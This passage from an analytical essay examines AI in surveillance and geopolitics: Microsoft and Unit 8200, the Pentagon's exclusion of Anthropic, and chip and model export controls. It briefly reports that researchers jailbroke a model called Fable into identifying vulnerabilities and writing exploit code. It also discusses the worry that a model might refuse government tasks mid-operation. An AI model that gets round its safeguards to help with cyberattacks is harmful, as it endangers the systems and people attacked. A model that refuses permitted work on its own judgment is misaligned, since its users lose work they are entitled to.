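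Sariel had wanted to track the whole population since a wave of stabbings in 2015, many of them by teenagers unknown to the security services. In a book published in 2021, he argued that traditional intelligence cannot predict an attack that the attacker may not have planned even a day earlier. Several of the journalists' sources said the archive had "saved Israeli lives", which is plausible because someone who announces a violent plan on the phone may be stopped. But the sources did not say how many attacks it had prevented, and nobody outside the unit can compare its results with what narrower surveillance of suspects would have achieved.

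The Israeli army responded that it works with companies under legally supervised agreements and follows international law, and that its purpose is to fight terrorism and protect Israel and its people. After the article came out, the army denied that Microsoft had ever helped it store or process data. This denial is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft did next, unless the army meant only that Microsoft staff did not handle the data.

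### Microsoft's withdrawal of services

Microsoft first told the journalists that it had never known of the unit using its services to surveil civilians or collect their calls. It described its work with Unit 8200 as cybersecurity and said an earlier review had found no evidence that the army had used Azure to harm people in Gaza. On 15 August 2025 the company opened an external inquiry that it called "urgent", as Davies and Abraham (2025) reported in *Microsoft launches inquiry into claims Israel used its tech for mass surveillance*.

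Six weeks later Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defence ministry (published as Smith's *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). These included specific cloud storage and AI services, according to Crouse's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry’s Azure Access After Surveillance Report* (2025). Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025) noted that the review had found preliminary evidence supporting the press reports and that Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued.

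The decision showed that a provider can enforce its own terms against an army, but it probably did not end the surveillance. According to a Guardian article carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025), the unit apparently moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August report and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. One source had also told +972 Magazine that the unit would have spent considerably less by buying its own servers. Losing Azure may therefore have delayed and inconvenienced the unit without destroying the archive.

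Rights groups wanted Microsoft to go further. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025) contains a joint appeal for the company to suspend any business that contributes to grave abuses by the Israeli military or other government bodies. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties later complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, because Microsoft has its European headquarters in Ireland. The complaint alleges that processing the data "facilitated war crimes, crimes against humanity, and genocide", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*.

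In a 2022 opinion, also among the documents that +972 Magazine described, Israel's Justice Ministry had warned that France and Germany required companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations, and that courts could order a provider to restrict its services to Israel. Storing the data in Europe gave the unit more space but exposed the archive to foreign law.

### How the cases came to light

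Nover explains in *OpenAI digs up a Chinese surveillance tool* that OpenAI found the Peer Review tool because the tool's developers used ChatGPT to debug their code. The provider of a hosted chatbot can log each request, so its investigators can look for patterns across accounts. These users wrote in Chinese, worked during mainland Chinese office hours and repeatedly returned to the same project.

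OpenAI's records covered sales pitches, code repairs and an employee's performance review, but not the monitoring itself, which would have run on Llama. If the developers had also used Llama for debugging, OpenAI would have received no record of that work. Neither would Meta, because the developer of an open-weight model does not see what people do with their own copies. The only outside logs would be a cloud company's, if the users had rented their computers from one.

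A state that wants to hide its surveillance therefore has good reason to host its own model. Some users may not bother for routine tasks, especially if a foreign chatbot writes better English. In June 2026 OpenAI was still finding people in China who used ChatGPT for such work, and said it could not determine why they had chosen an American product. Providers will keep catching careless users through their logs. But as open-weight models improve, a fall in detected cases could mean either less surveillance or a shift to private servers. Even when operators use hosted models, each company sees only how its own are used. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) notes that the Chinese operators the company banned also appeared to have used, or tried to use, another American laboratory's models.

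Microsoft hosted the Israeli archive, but outsiders learned about it through a leak. A cloud company does not normally listen to the audio files that a customer stores, so it has less information about misuse than a chatbot provider does. However, one intelligence source said that Microsoft's Israeli managers knew the unit had run out of space and that the files were audio, which made their nature "pretty clear". The company also expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, which gave it a strong incentive not to ask questions. Once the story was public, Microsoft's inquiry found supporting evidence within six weeks. Provider monitoring failed here mainly because nobody with the power to act had looked closely enough.

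Procurement records can expose systems that no outside provider hosts. In September 2025 the Tibet branch of China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, published a tender to move a Tibetan language model onto servers with Huawei's AI chips. Ryan and colleagues could learn of the model from the tender alone, though it does not show who would use the model or for what. A government can classify its tenders at any time. Leaks can happen without the state's permission, but they require an insider who objects. Some members of Unit 8200 had disliked the Azure project because it put sensitive material on servers abroad.

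## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over domestic surveillance

Microsoft restricted an army's use of its services only after journalists had exposed the surveillance. Anthropic tried to limit the use of Claude in advance, and in 2026 the US government excluded the company from defence work after it refused to drop those limits. The two sides disagreed over whether a supplier could rule out the use of its model for mass surveillance, and the case is not evidence that the Pentagon used Claude in that way. Two federal courts have since reached different conclusions about the government's response.

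Much of what is publicly known about the negotiations comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised emails and sworn statements from both sides.

### From "all lawful uses" to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department used a version called Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. That July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects a target and fires without a human decision.

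Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions. It could not see officials' prompts or the risk score that Claude Gov recorded for each one. OpenAI caught Chinese users of ChatGPT through its own logs, but Anthropic had no comparable logs of officials' use. If an agency had broken the surveillance clause, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from the agency, a contractor or a leak.

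In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended this demand to other suppliers, ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

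Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run a lethal weapon by itself. The company objected to domestic surveillance partly for the same reason, since Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also believed that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address", an objection that would apply even if the model worked perfectly.

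The negotiations were polite but produced either a serious misunderstanding or a serious disagreement. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, later said under oath that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either prohibition. Anthropic's offer to permit exceptions made its terms more flexible, but Michael thought it gave the company an "approval role" in military operations.

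Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses of Claude by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would label the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

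These threats are hard to reconcile, because using the Defense Production Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, while applying the supply-chain label meant treating it as a danger. The government chose the label. If it had used the Act instead, Anthropic would have lost the option to walk away, which is a supplier's main protection against terms it dislikes.

### The directives of 27 February

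On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the demand. In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as Defense to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. He also told every company that did business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

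Within days, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its government-wide platform, and other agencies, including the Treasury and State Departments, cut off access. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the government later conceded that Hegseth had no authority to impose the wider ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic.

Michael set out the formal justification afterwards, in a four-page memorandum he wrote on 2 March. He argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the risk had grown as the company insisted on its terms and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and told him "we are very close here".

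### Two statutes, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. Challenges under one of these laws, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The other case, which also covered the directives of 27 February, went to Judge Lin in San Francisco.

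On 26 March Judge Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction that suspended the directives and the designation before her but left the Pentagon free to switch to other suppliers. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the department obtained AI during an active military conflict.

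The final rulings followed on 27 August and 25 September. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the exclusion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
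| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Broadest conduct covered | to "subvert" a system | to "manipulate" a product |
| Is a hostile motive required? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation and directives unlawful | Exclusion from Pentagon work stands |

Section 3252 required the department to have grounds to fear covert sabotage by an adversary, and Judge Lin found none. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, and the government had largely dropped its claim that the company had secret access to Claude once it was in use at the department. The government also accepted that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. It still argued that it could not trust Anthropic, but Judge Lin saw little sign of real fear, because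 officials had kept negotiating with the company and news reports indicated that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

The D.C. Circuit majority held that a supplier "manipulates" a product when it openly trains restrictions into it. According to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but held that the definition depends on what the company does, not why. They also had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions in the other case, so both courts could be right about what the statutes mean.

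Their constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Judge Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements. She relied on Hegseth's attack on the company's "arrogance" and on the complaints about the press in Michael's memorandum. The D.C. Circuit found that the contract dispute had caused the designation under § 4713. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority noted that the department had done business with Anthropic during the company's years of advocacy for AI safety. That is good evidence that officials could tolerate the company's general opinions, but weaker evidence of how they reacted when it criticised them.

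The courts also disagreed about fair procedure. Judge Lin held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before punishing it. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the department needed to act quickly and held that a hearing afterwards was enough.

### Could Anthropic have interfered with Claude?

The D.C. Circuit's ruling depended on a practical worry that Claude might refuse to do something the Pentagon needed. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as writing that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage". The majority noted that built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from carrying out government users' requests more than once.

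Judge Lin's findings make this worry seem less serious. The refusals she described happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. On defence systems, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it. To change the model's behaviour, it would have to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud suppliers would test before using.

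There was some risk, however. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a comparison of the rulings by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the D.C. Circuit relied on Anthropic's role in training Claude and its theoretical ability to supply updates. A company that trains each new version of a model could teach it to refuse certain tasks, and tests might miss a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances. But this is true of every AI supplier, and Anthropic differed mainly in having told the department which uses it objected to.

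The two courts also gave different weight to an incident during a military operation overseas. The D.C. Circuit described a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude in the operation, and said this dispute left the department unsure that the model would perform. In Judge Lin's account, an Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software contractor, the government identified no attempt to stop the operation, and Amodei told the department before the directives that Anthropic had no objection. Even so, a commander would understandably dislike having to wait for that assurance.

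### What the rulings leave in place

The Pentagon may continue to remove Claude from its systems and to stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, and Judge Lin's ruling removed the wider ban on doing business with the company.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could apply well beyond AI. The National Law Review's analysis points out that almost any online software supplier can cut off a customer who does not pay, and could therefore "deny" the government its product in the statute's sense. Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had meant the law for hostile or deceptive conduct. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat to national security.

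Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample. Neither side had announced a settlement by 20 November.

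### Why lawful surveillance can still be mass surveillance

A promise to use AI only lawfully would not rule out mass surveillance, because US law mostly regulates how the government obtains information. It places far fewer limits on what officials may work out from information they already hold.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location records from a phone company. But phone apps also collect location data, which brokers sell, and the Court did not decide whether the government needs a warrant for data it buys. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, told Congress that it did not think it needed one. In 2022 a panel advising the Director of National Intelligence warned that commercial data covers nearly everyone, and that much of it is as sensitive as information that agencies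 could once obtain only by targeting someone.

An agency could buy location data for a million phones, link the phones to names by where they spend each night, and use a model to identify which owners attend protests or visit a particular mosque. This would be mass surveillance, but its legality would depend on the agency's authority, its internal rules and constitutional questions that courts have not fully answered. A contract clause that allows "all lawful uses" lets the government's own lawyers decide those questions first.

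Foreign-intelligence law leaves a different gap. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, as Congress renewed it in 2024, lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from US companies without a warrant for each target. When Americans write to those foreigners, the agencies obtain their messages too, and can search the collection for a particular American, within certain rules but generally without a warrant. Agencies conduct much of their overseas collection under Executive Order 12333, a 1981 presidential order, and no court approves the targets. A model could summarise every American's messages in such a collection even though the agency never set out to collect them.

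Anthropic's exclusion would have barred some of these uses, but only against Americans. Its policy allowed the Pentagon to analyse foreign intelligence, so a Pentagon archive of foreigners' phone calls, like Unit 8200's archive of Palestinian calls, might not have broken the contract.

The Pentagon also has a reasonable complaint about the wording, because "mass surveillance" has no settled definition in US law. An analyst who uses Claude to search a large database for foreign spies may also be examining thousands of innocent Americans' records, and can't tell from a contract that merely bans "mass surveillance" whether to stop. Anthropic could have answered this with a precise definition, and the two sides did exchange draft language, but a clause detailed enough to apply in secret work would have been hard to write.

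### The agreement with OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The published terms allow use for all lawful purposes and refer to existing surveillance law. After criticism, OpenAI added wording in early March that bars the Pentagon from intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies.

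On paper, this promise addresses the commercial-data gap more directly than a general ban on mass surveillance does. But it has to be read consistently with existing law, so it arguably adds little. The word "intentionally" may also exclude information about Americans that an agency picks up while watching foreigners. Like Anthropic's clause, the promise gives foreigners no protection.

The companies also planned to enforce their limits differently. If OpenAI's cloud-only deployment and safety systems work as it claims, it has a better chance of noticing a breach than Anthropic did. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on the day Anthropic lost the government's business, so his opinion is no more independent than OpenAI's.

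The OpenAI agreement makes it harder to believe that the Pentagon would have rejected every limit on surveillance. Officials may have preferred OpenAI's wording because it stayed closer to existing law, or because OpenAI did not ask for a say over exceptions. Or they may simply have been angry with Anthropic. Judge Lin thought the record plausibly showed that the government would have quietly made a deal with Anthropic after publicly punishing it.

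### Who should decide what is allowed

The argument for the Pentagon is that elected officials answer to voters, Congress and the courts for how they use force and intelligence, while a company's executives do not. Illegal uses are already prohibited, so a supplier's extra restriction only matters when it blocks something lawful, and the company then overrules a choice that the law left to the government. Because the company also trains the model, it might be able to enforce its opinion in the middle of an operation. On this view, the Pentagon should insist on all lawful uses and replace any supplier that refuses.

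Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends a version of this for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier becoming critical to military work while keeping control over lawful uses of its product.

This is a strong case for changing suppliers, which Judge Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but it does not justify telling unrelated contractors to boycott the old supplier. Anthropic also had little veto power if, as Hegseth said, many other companies were willing to sell without its conditions. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to one of them. The argument also assumes that elected government has decided what is lawful, but in intelligence work the executive's lawyers often decide this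 in secret, and the people affected may never learn enough to challenge the decision in court.

The argument for Anthropic's side is that it may refuse to take part in mass domestic surveillance even where no statute clearly forbids it. Congress wrote much of surveillance law when a shortage of analysts limited what agencies could do with the data they held. Language models have weakened that limit, and Congress has not yet responded. Anthropic also knows a good deal about what its model can do and where it fails. Companies can ordinarily decline to supply a product for a purpose they think harmful, particularly if they say so before signing a contract.

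One objection is that outdated law is a reason for Congress to act and gives a company no special authority to fill the gap. Another supplier might use the same reasoning to refuse to help defend an ally, and many of Anthropic's supporters would then want the government to prevail. A company still has a right not to participate, and that right is worth protecting. But refusal achieves little when competitors are willing to take the work, as several were, because a determined government can carry out the surveillance with another company's model.

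The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, joined a brief by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026) in support of Anthropic's case in San Francisco. But it has argued that people's privacy should not depend on contract negotiations between the military and a technology company, and that Congress should restrict the surveillance itself.

Unlike a contract with one company, a statute could cover every supplier, as well as open-weight models that the Pentagon runs itself, and it would not lapse when a company changed its policy. Congress has found it difficult to pass one. In April 2024 the House of Representatives approved the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate did not pass it. Such a law would also need overseers with access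 to classified systems, which Anthropic lacked. Congressional intelligence committees and inspectors general have some of that access, but they focus mainly on the rights of Americans, and much of the surveillance is of people in other countries.

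## Control of chips and models as economic leverage

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from defence work because the company would not lift its limits on Claude. Three months later, on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to withhold its two newest models from all foreign nationals. Politicians in several countries that rely on American AI concluded that Washington could cut off their access. China has similar control over rare-earth metals, which other countries need for electric motors, weapons and advanced electronics. A government with this kind of control can use it to deny a rival military technology, to bargain or to protect an economic lead, and will usually describe the purpose as security.

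### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) described the general mechanism in their article on "weaponized interdependence", before AI models were an important example of it. They begin with how international networks grow. Banks, internet companies and manufacturers prefer to connect to whoever already has the most connections, because a service is often more useful when more people use it and a central firm learns from all its customers. A few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. These hubs are difficult to leave. A bank, for example, gains little from joining a new payment network unless other banks join too.

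Companies build these hubs to make money, but a state with legal authority over a hub can use it for political purposes. It can deny other countries access to the hub or penalise them for using it, which Farrell and Newman call the *chokepoint effect*. It can also collect the information that passes through the hub. They call this the *panopticon effect*, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer could watch everybody.

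The state also needs domestic laws and institutions that let it give the necessary orders. Farrell and Newman compare SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international transfers, with internet communications. The United States and its allies could both obtain information from SWIFT and cut countries off from it. On the internet, the United States could make American companies hand over information, but in 2019 it had no domestic institutions for demanding that they cut off other states. The June 2026 order suggests that export-control law now gives it that power, at least for AI models.

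Farrell and Newman distinguish weaponized interdependence from the power of having a large market that others want to sell to, and from being the only supplier of a product that one particular country needs. They also exclude ordinary commodities with many suppliers. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, uses the term for a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain "a bargaining advantage". A state may therefore have this power for years without using it to bargain.

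A hosted AI model could produce both effects. People in many countries send requests to one American company's data centres, so a government that can give the company orders might stop the service or demand its records. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5, one of the two models in the June order, for 30 days to investigate misuse. No public information about the order suggests that officials wanted foreign users' prompts, but a foreign ministry that used Fable for sensitive work would have to consider the possibility.

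Chips give the exporting country less ongoing control. A buyer can keep using a chip after relations with the seller's government break down. The chip does not normally transmit data about its use, although some treaty designs would require chips to disclose their location. The exporting country's leverage comes from the buyer's need for more chips and newer ones.

### Who has the computing power

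According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. American institutions also produced 59 notable AI models that year, compared with 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else.

These figures leave out clusters that are not publicly known, which may include military ones. They also measure where the machines are, although The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) reports them as shares that each country "controls". An American cloud company's data centre in Norway would count towards the rest of the world, yet the US government could still give orders to its owner. The share within American legal reach is therefore probably higher than 75%.

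The United States does not control every stage of chip production, however. The UN panel lists three companies that each have at least 80% of the world market for one stage: Nvidia, which designs AI chips in the United States; TSMC, which manufactures the most advanced chips in Taiwan; and ASML, a Dutch company that makes the lithography machines TSMC needs. The US government can influence the two foreign companies because its export rules also cover some foreign products made with American technology. The Taiwanese and Dutch governments could apply opposing pressure.

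China is stronger in AI research than in computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes that about 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. China also receives nearly 70% of AI patents, though the number of patents is a poor measure of their usefulness. Having this many researchers puts China in a good position to design substitutes for what it cannot import.

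Most countries have neither the chips nor the researchers to develop advanced AI. The UN panel recommends wider access to computing power partly because it would "mitigate the coercive power of withdrawing compute support". Developing countries had complained to the UN about economic coercion in general well before the panel made this recommendation. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Second Committee* (2025) includes a draft resolution on the use of economic measures to coerce developing countries.

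### American controls on AI chips

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022. The Commerce Department argued that China could use them to develop weapons, plan military operations and commit human rights abuses. The US government did not offer to lift the restrictions in return for a change in Chinese policy, so they were close to a pure security measure.

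In January 2025, during its last days in office, the Biden administration extended the system to most of the world with a rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Eighteen close allies and partners would have kept nearly free access to American chips, while China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes would have received almost none. Countries in between, including Poland and Portugal, would each have been limited to roughly 50,000 of the leading chips of the time. The rule would also have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models.

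The rule's stated purpose was to keep advanced AI from hostile states and to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. But a government could double its national limit on chips by signing an agreement to align its export controls and technology security with US ones. This was close to a policy demand, because Washington would have created the shortage and then offered relief to governments that changed their rules. In the rule's defence, suppliers of dangerous goods often ask for safeguards, and a promise not to pass chips on to China is clearly related to the rule's purpose.

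The national limits never took effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule. One of its objections was that the rule downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status".

The new administration was more willing to bargain with China directly. In April 2025 it started requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier controls. In July it agreed to let sales resume. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of a trade deal under which China would supply rare-earth magnets. He also said the aim was to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". In August the government arranged to receive 15% of the revenue from such sales.

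The terms then loosened. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. A rule published the following month provided for case-by-case review, required independent testing and safeguards against military use, and limited sales to China to half the volume sold in the United States. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* quotes Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, describing the policy as permissive "in exchange for a cut of the take".

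The controls seem to have held Chinese developers back. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The size of the effect is uncertain, because American companies have also spent far more on data centres than Chinese ones. The controls have given Chinese companies a strong reason to design their own chips, and Beijing has discouraged them from relying on Nvidia's.

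The H20 deal is the clearest evidence that Washington has used chip controls for leverage. If the chip was too dangerous for China to have in April, getting magnets and a share of the revenue in return did not make it safer in July. The administration could answer that China would otherwise have bought from Huawei, and that a dependent rival is less dangerous than a self-sufficient one. That strategy is coherent, but its purpose is to keep China dependent. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) openly states the broader aim of "global dominance through technology exports".

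### China's controls on rare earths

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which manufacturers need for strong permanent magnets. China mines most of the world's supply and refines around 90% of it. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on almost every country, China began requiring export licences for seven of the metals and for magnets containing them. The commerce ministry said it was protecting national security and meeting China's obligations to prevent the spread of weapons.

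This explanation was plausible, since fighter aircraft and missiles contain rare-earth magnets. But ordinary manufacturers ran short of magnets within weeks. Ford stopped production at a Chicago car plant for a week in May because of the shortage, and carmakers in Europe and Japan also ran short, although their governments had no part in the American tariffs.

In October 2025 China announced much broader rules, which covered five more metals and some products made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. Officials would decide case by case whether to allow rare earths for the most advanced chips and for AI research with possible military uses. Beijing appears to have copied the technique of controlling foreign-made products from American export controls.

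Neither announcement included an explicit demand, but the timing and the settlement are good evidence of bargaining. Shortly before the October rules, Washington had extended its export blacklist to companies majority-owned by blacklisted firms. After the rules were announced, Trump threatened China with an additional 100% tariff. When he met President Xi Jinping on 30 October, China agreed to suspend the October rules until 10 November 2026, and the United States suspended the blacklist extension for a year and reduced a tariff. The April licensing system remained in place.

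The April controls were only partly an example of weaponized interdependence. Their force came mainly from an older kind of dependence, in which a country needs one supplier and has no ready alternative. The October rules were closer to Farrell and Newman's idea, because Beijing was trying to use China's central place in supply chains to decide what companies in other countries could sell to each other.

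Under the EU regulation discussed earlier, a demand can be implicit in a pattern of threats and offers. By that standard, both China and the United States have at times used export controls coercively. China answered tariffs with export licensing, and the United States offered to relax a security control to get magnets. Each government described its own restrictions as legitimate, and each could claim that it was responding to the other.

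### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that used it to find and fix software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US law treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even if the person is in the country.

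Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, although the order did not require it to cut off Americans. It did so because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed online. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and access to Fable returned the next day.

Law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for companies, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. it-daily's *After Claude Fable 5 Ban* traces the legal basis to the diffusion rule's category for model weights. If that is right, the administration relied on part of a rule it had promised to scrap.

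#### The security reason

Officials feared that users could "jailbreak" Fable, meaning trick it into ignoring its safeguards, and use it for cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. According to CyberScoop, their report convinced officials that more serious jailbreaks would soon follow.

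Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. In its tests, less capable models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 (from a Chinese family of open-weight models) could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic had a large commercial interest in this conclusion, but CyberScoop also found that the capabilities in the Amazon report were not cutting-edge. So the order probably denied attackers little that they could not get elsewhere.

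The government still had reason for concern. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model, so a jailbreak that exposed all of those abilities in Fable could have been very harmful. An official who had just learned of one bypass might well have wanted time to look for others. Anthropic had a better objection to the procedure. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law, and the order contained no specific details of the concern.

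#### What the government asked for

As far as the public record shows, the US did not demand anything from foreign governments in exchange for restoring access. US officials told Anthropic that the restrictions would end once it had addressed their security concerns, according to Bloomberg sources cited by Fortune (2026). The suspension therefore showed that the US could cut off other countries, but it was not economic coercion as the EU defines it.

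The government obtained concessions from Anthropic. Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* quotes a letter of 30 June in which Lutnick wrote that the company agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also interrupts more harmless programming work. It also promised the government expanded early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, rapid notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, and Anthropic may have wanted it anyway, but the company was in a weak negotiating position because the government had just shut down its main product.

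Officials also described the outcome in economic terms. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Lutnick said the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. The wording CyberScoop quotes is milder: Lutnick wrote of "alignment across the US Government", but added that the work would "strengthen America’s leadership in AI". A concern for leadership is compatible with a real security purpose, but it makes it harder for foreign customers to believe that Washington would cut them off only for safety reasons.

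#### The effect on other countries

Politicians across Europe called for more independence from American technology. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that some Europeans had long feared such a "kill switch". The immediate economic damage was probably limited, because Fable had been available for only three days and other models could do most of the same work. Security specialists had a stronger complaint, because the loss hurt allies' cyber capabilities, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports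 that more than 100 American and allied experts asked Washington in an open letter to reverse the decision.

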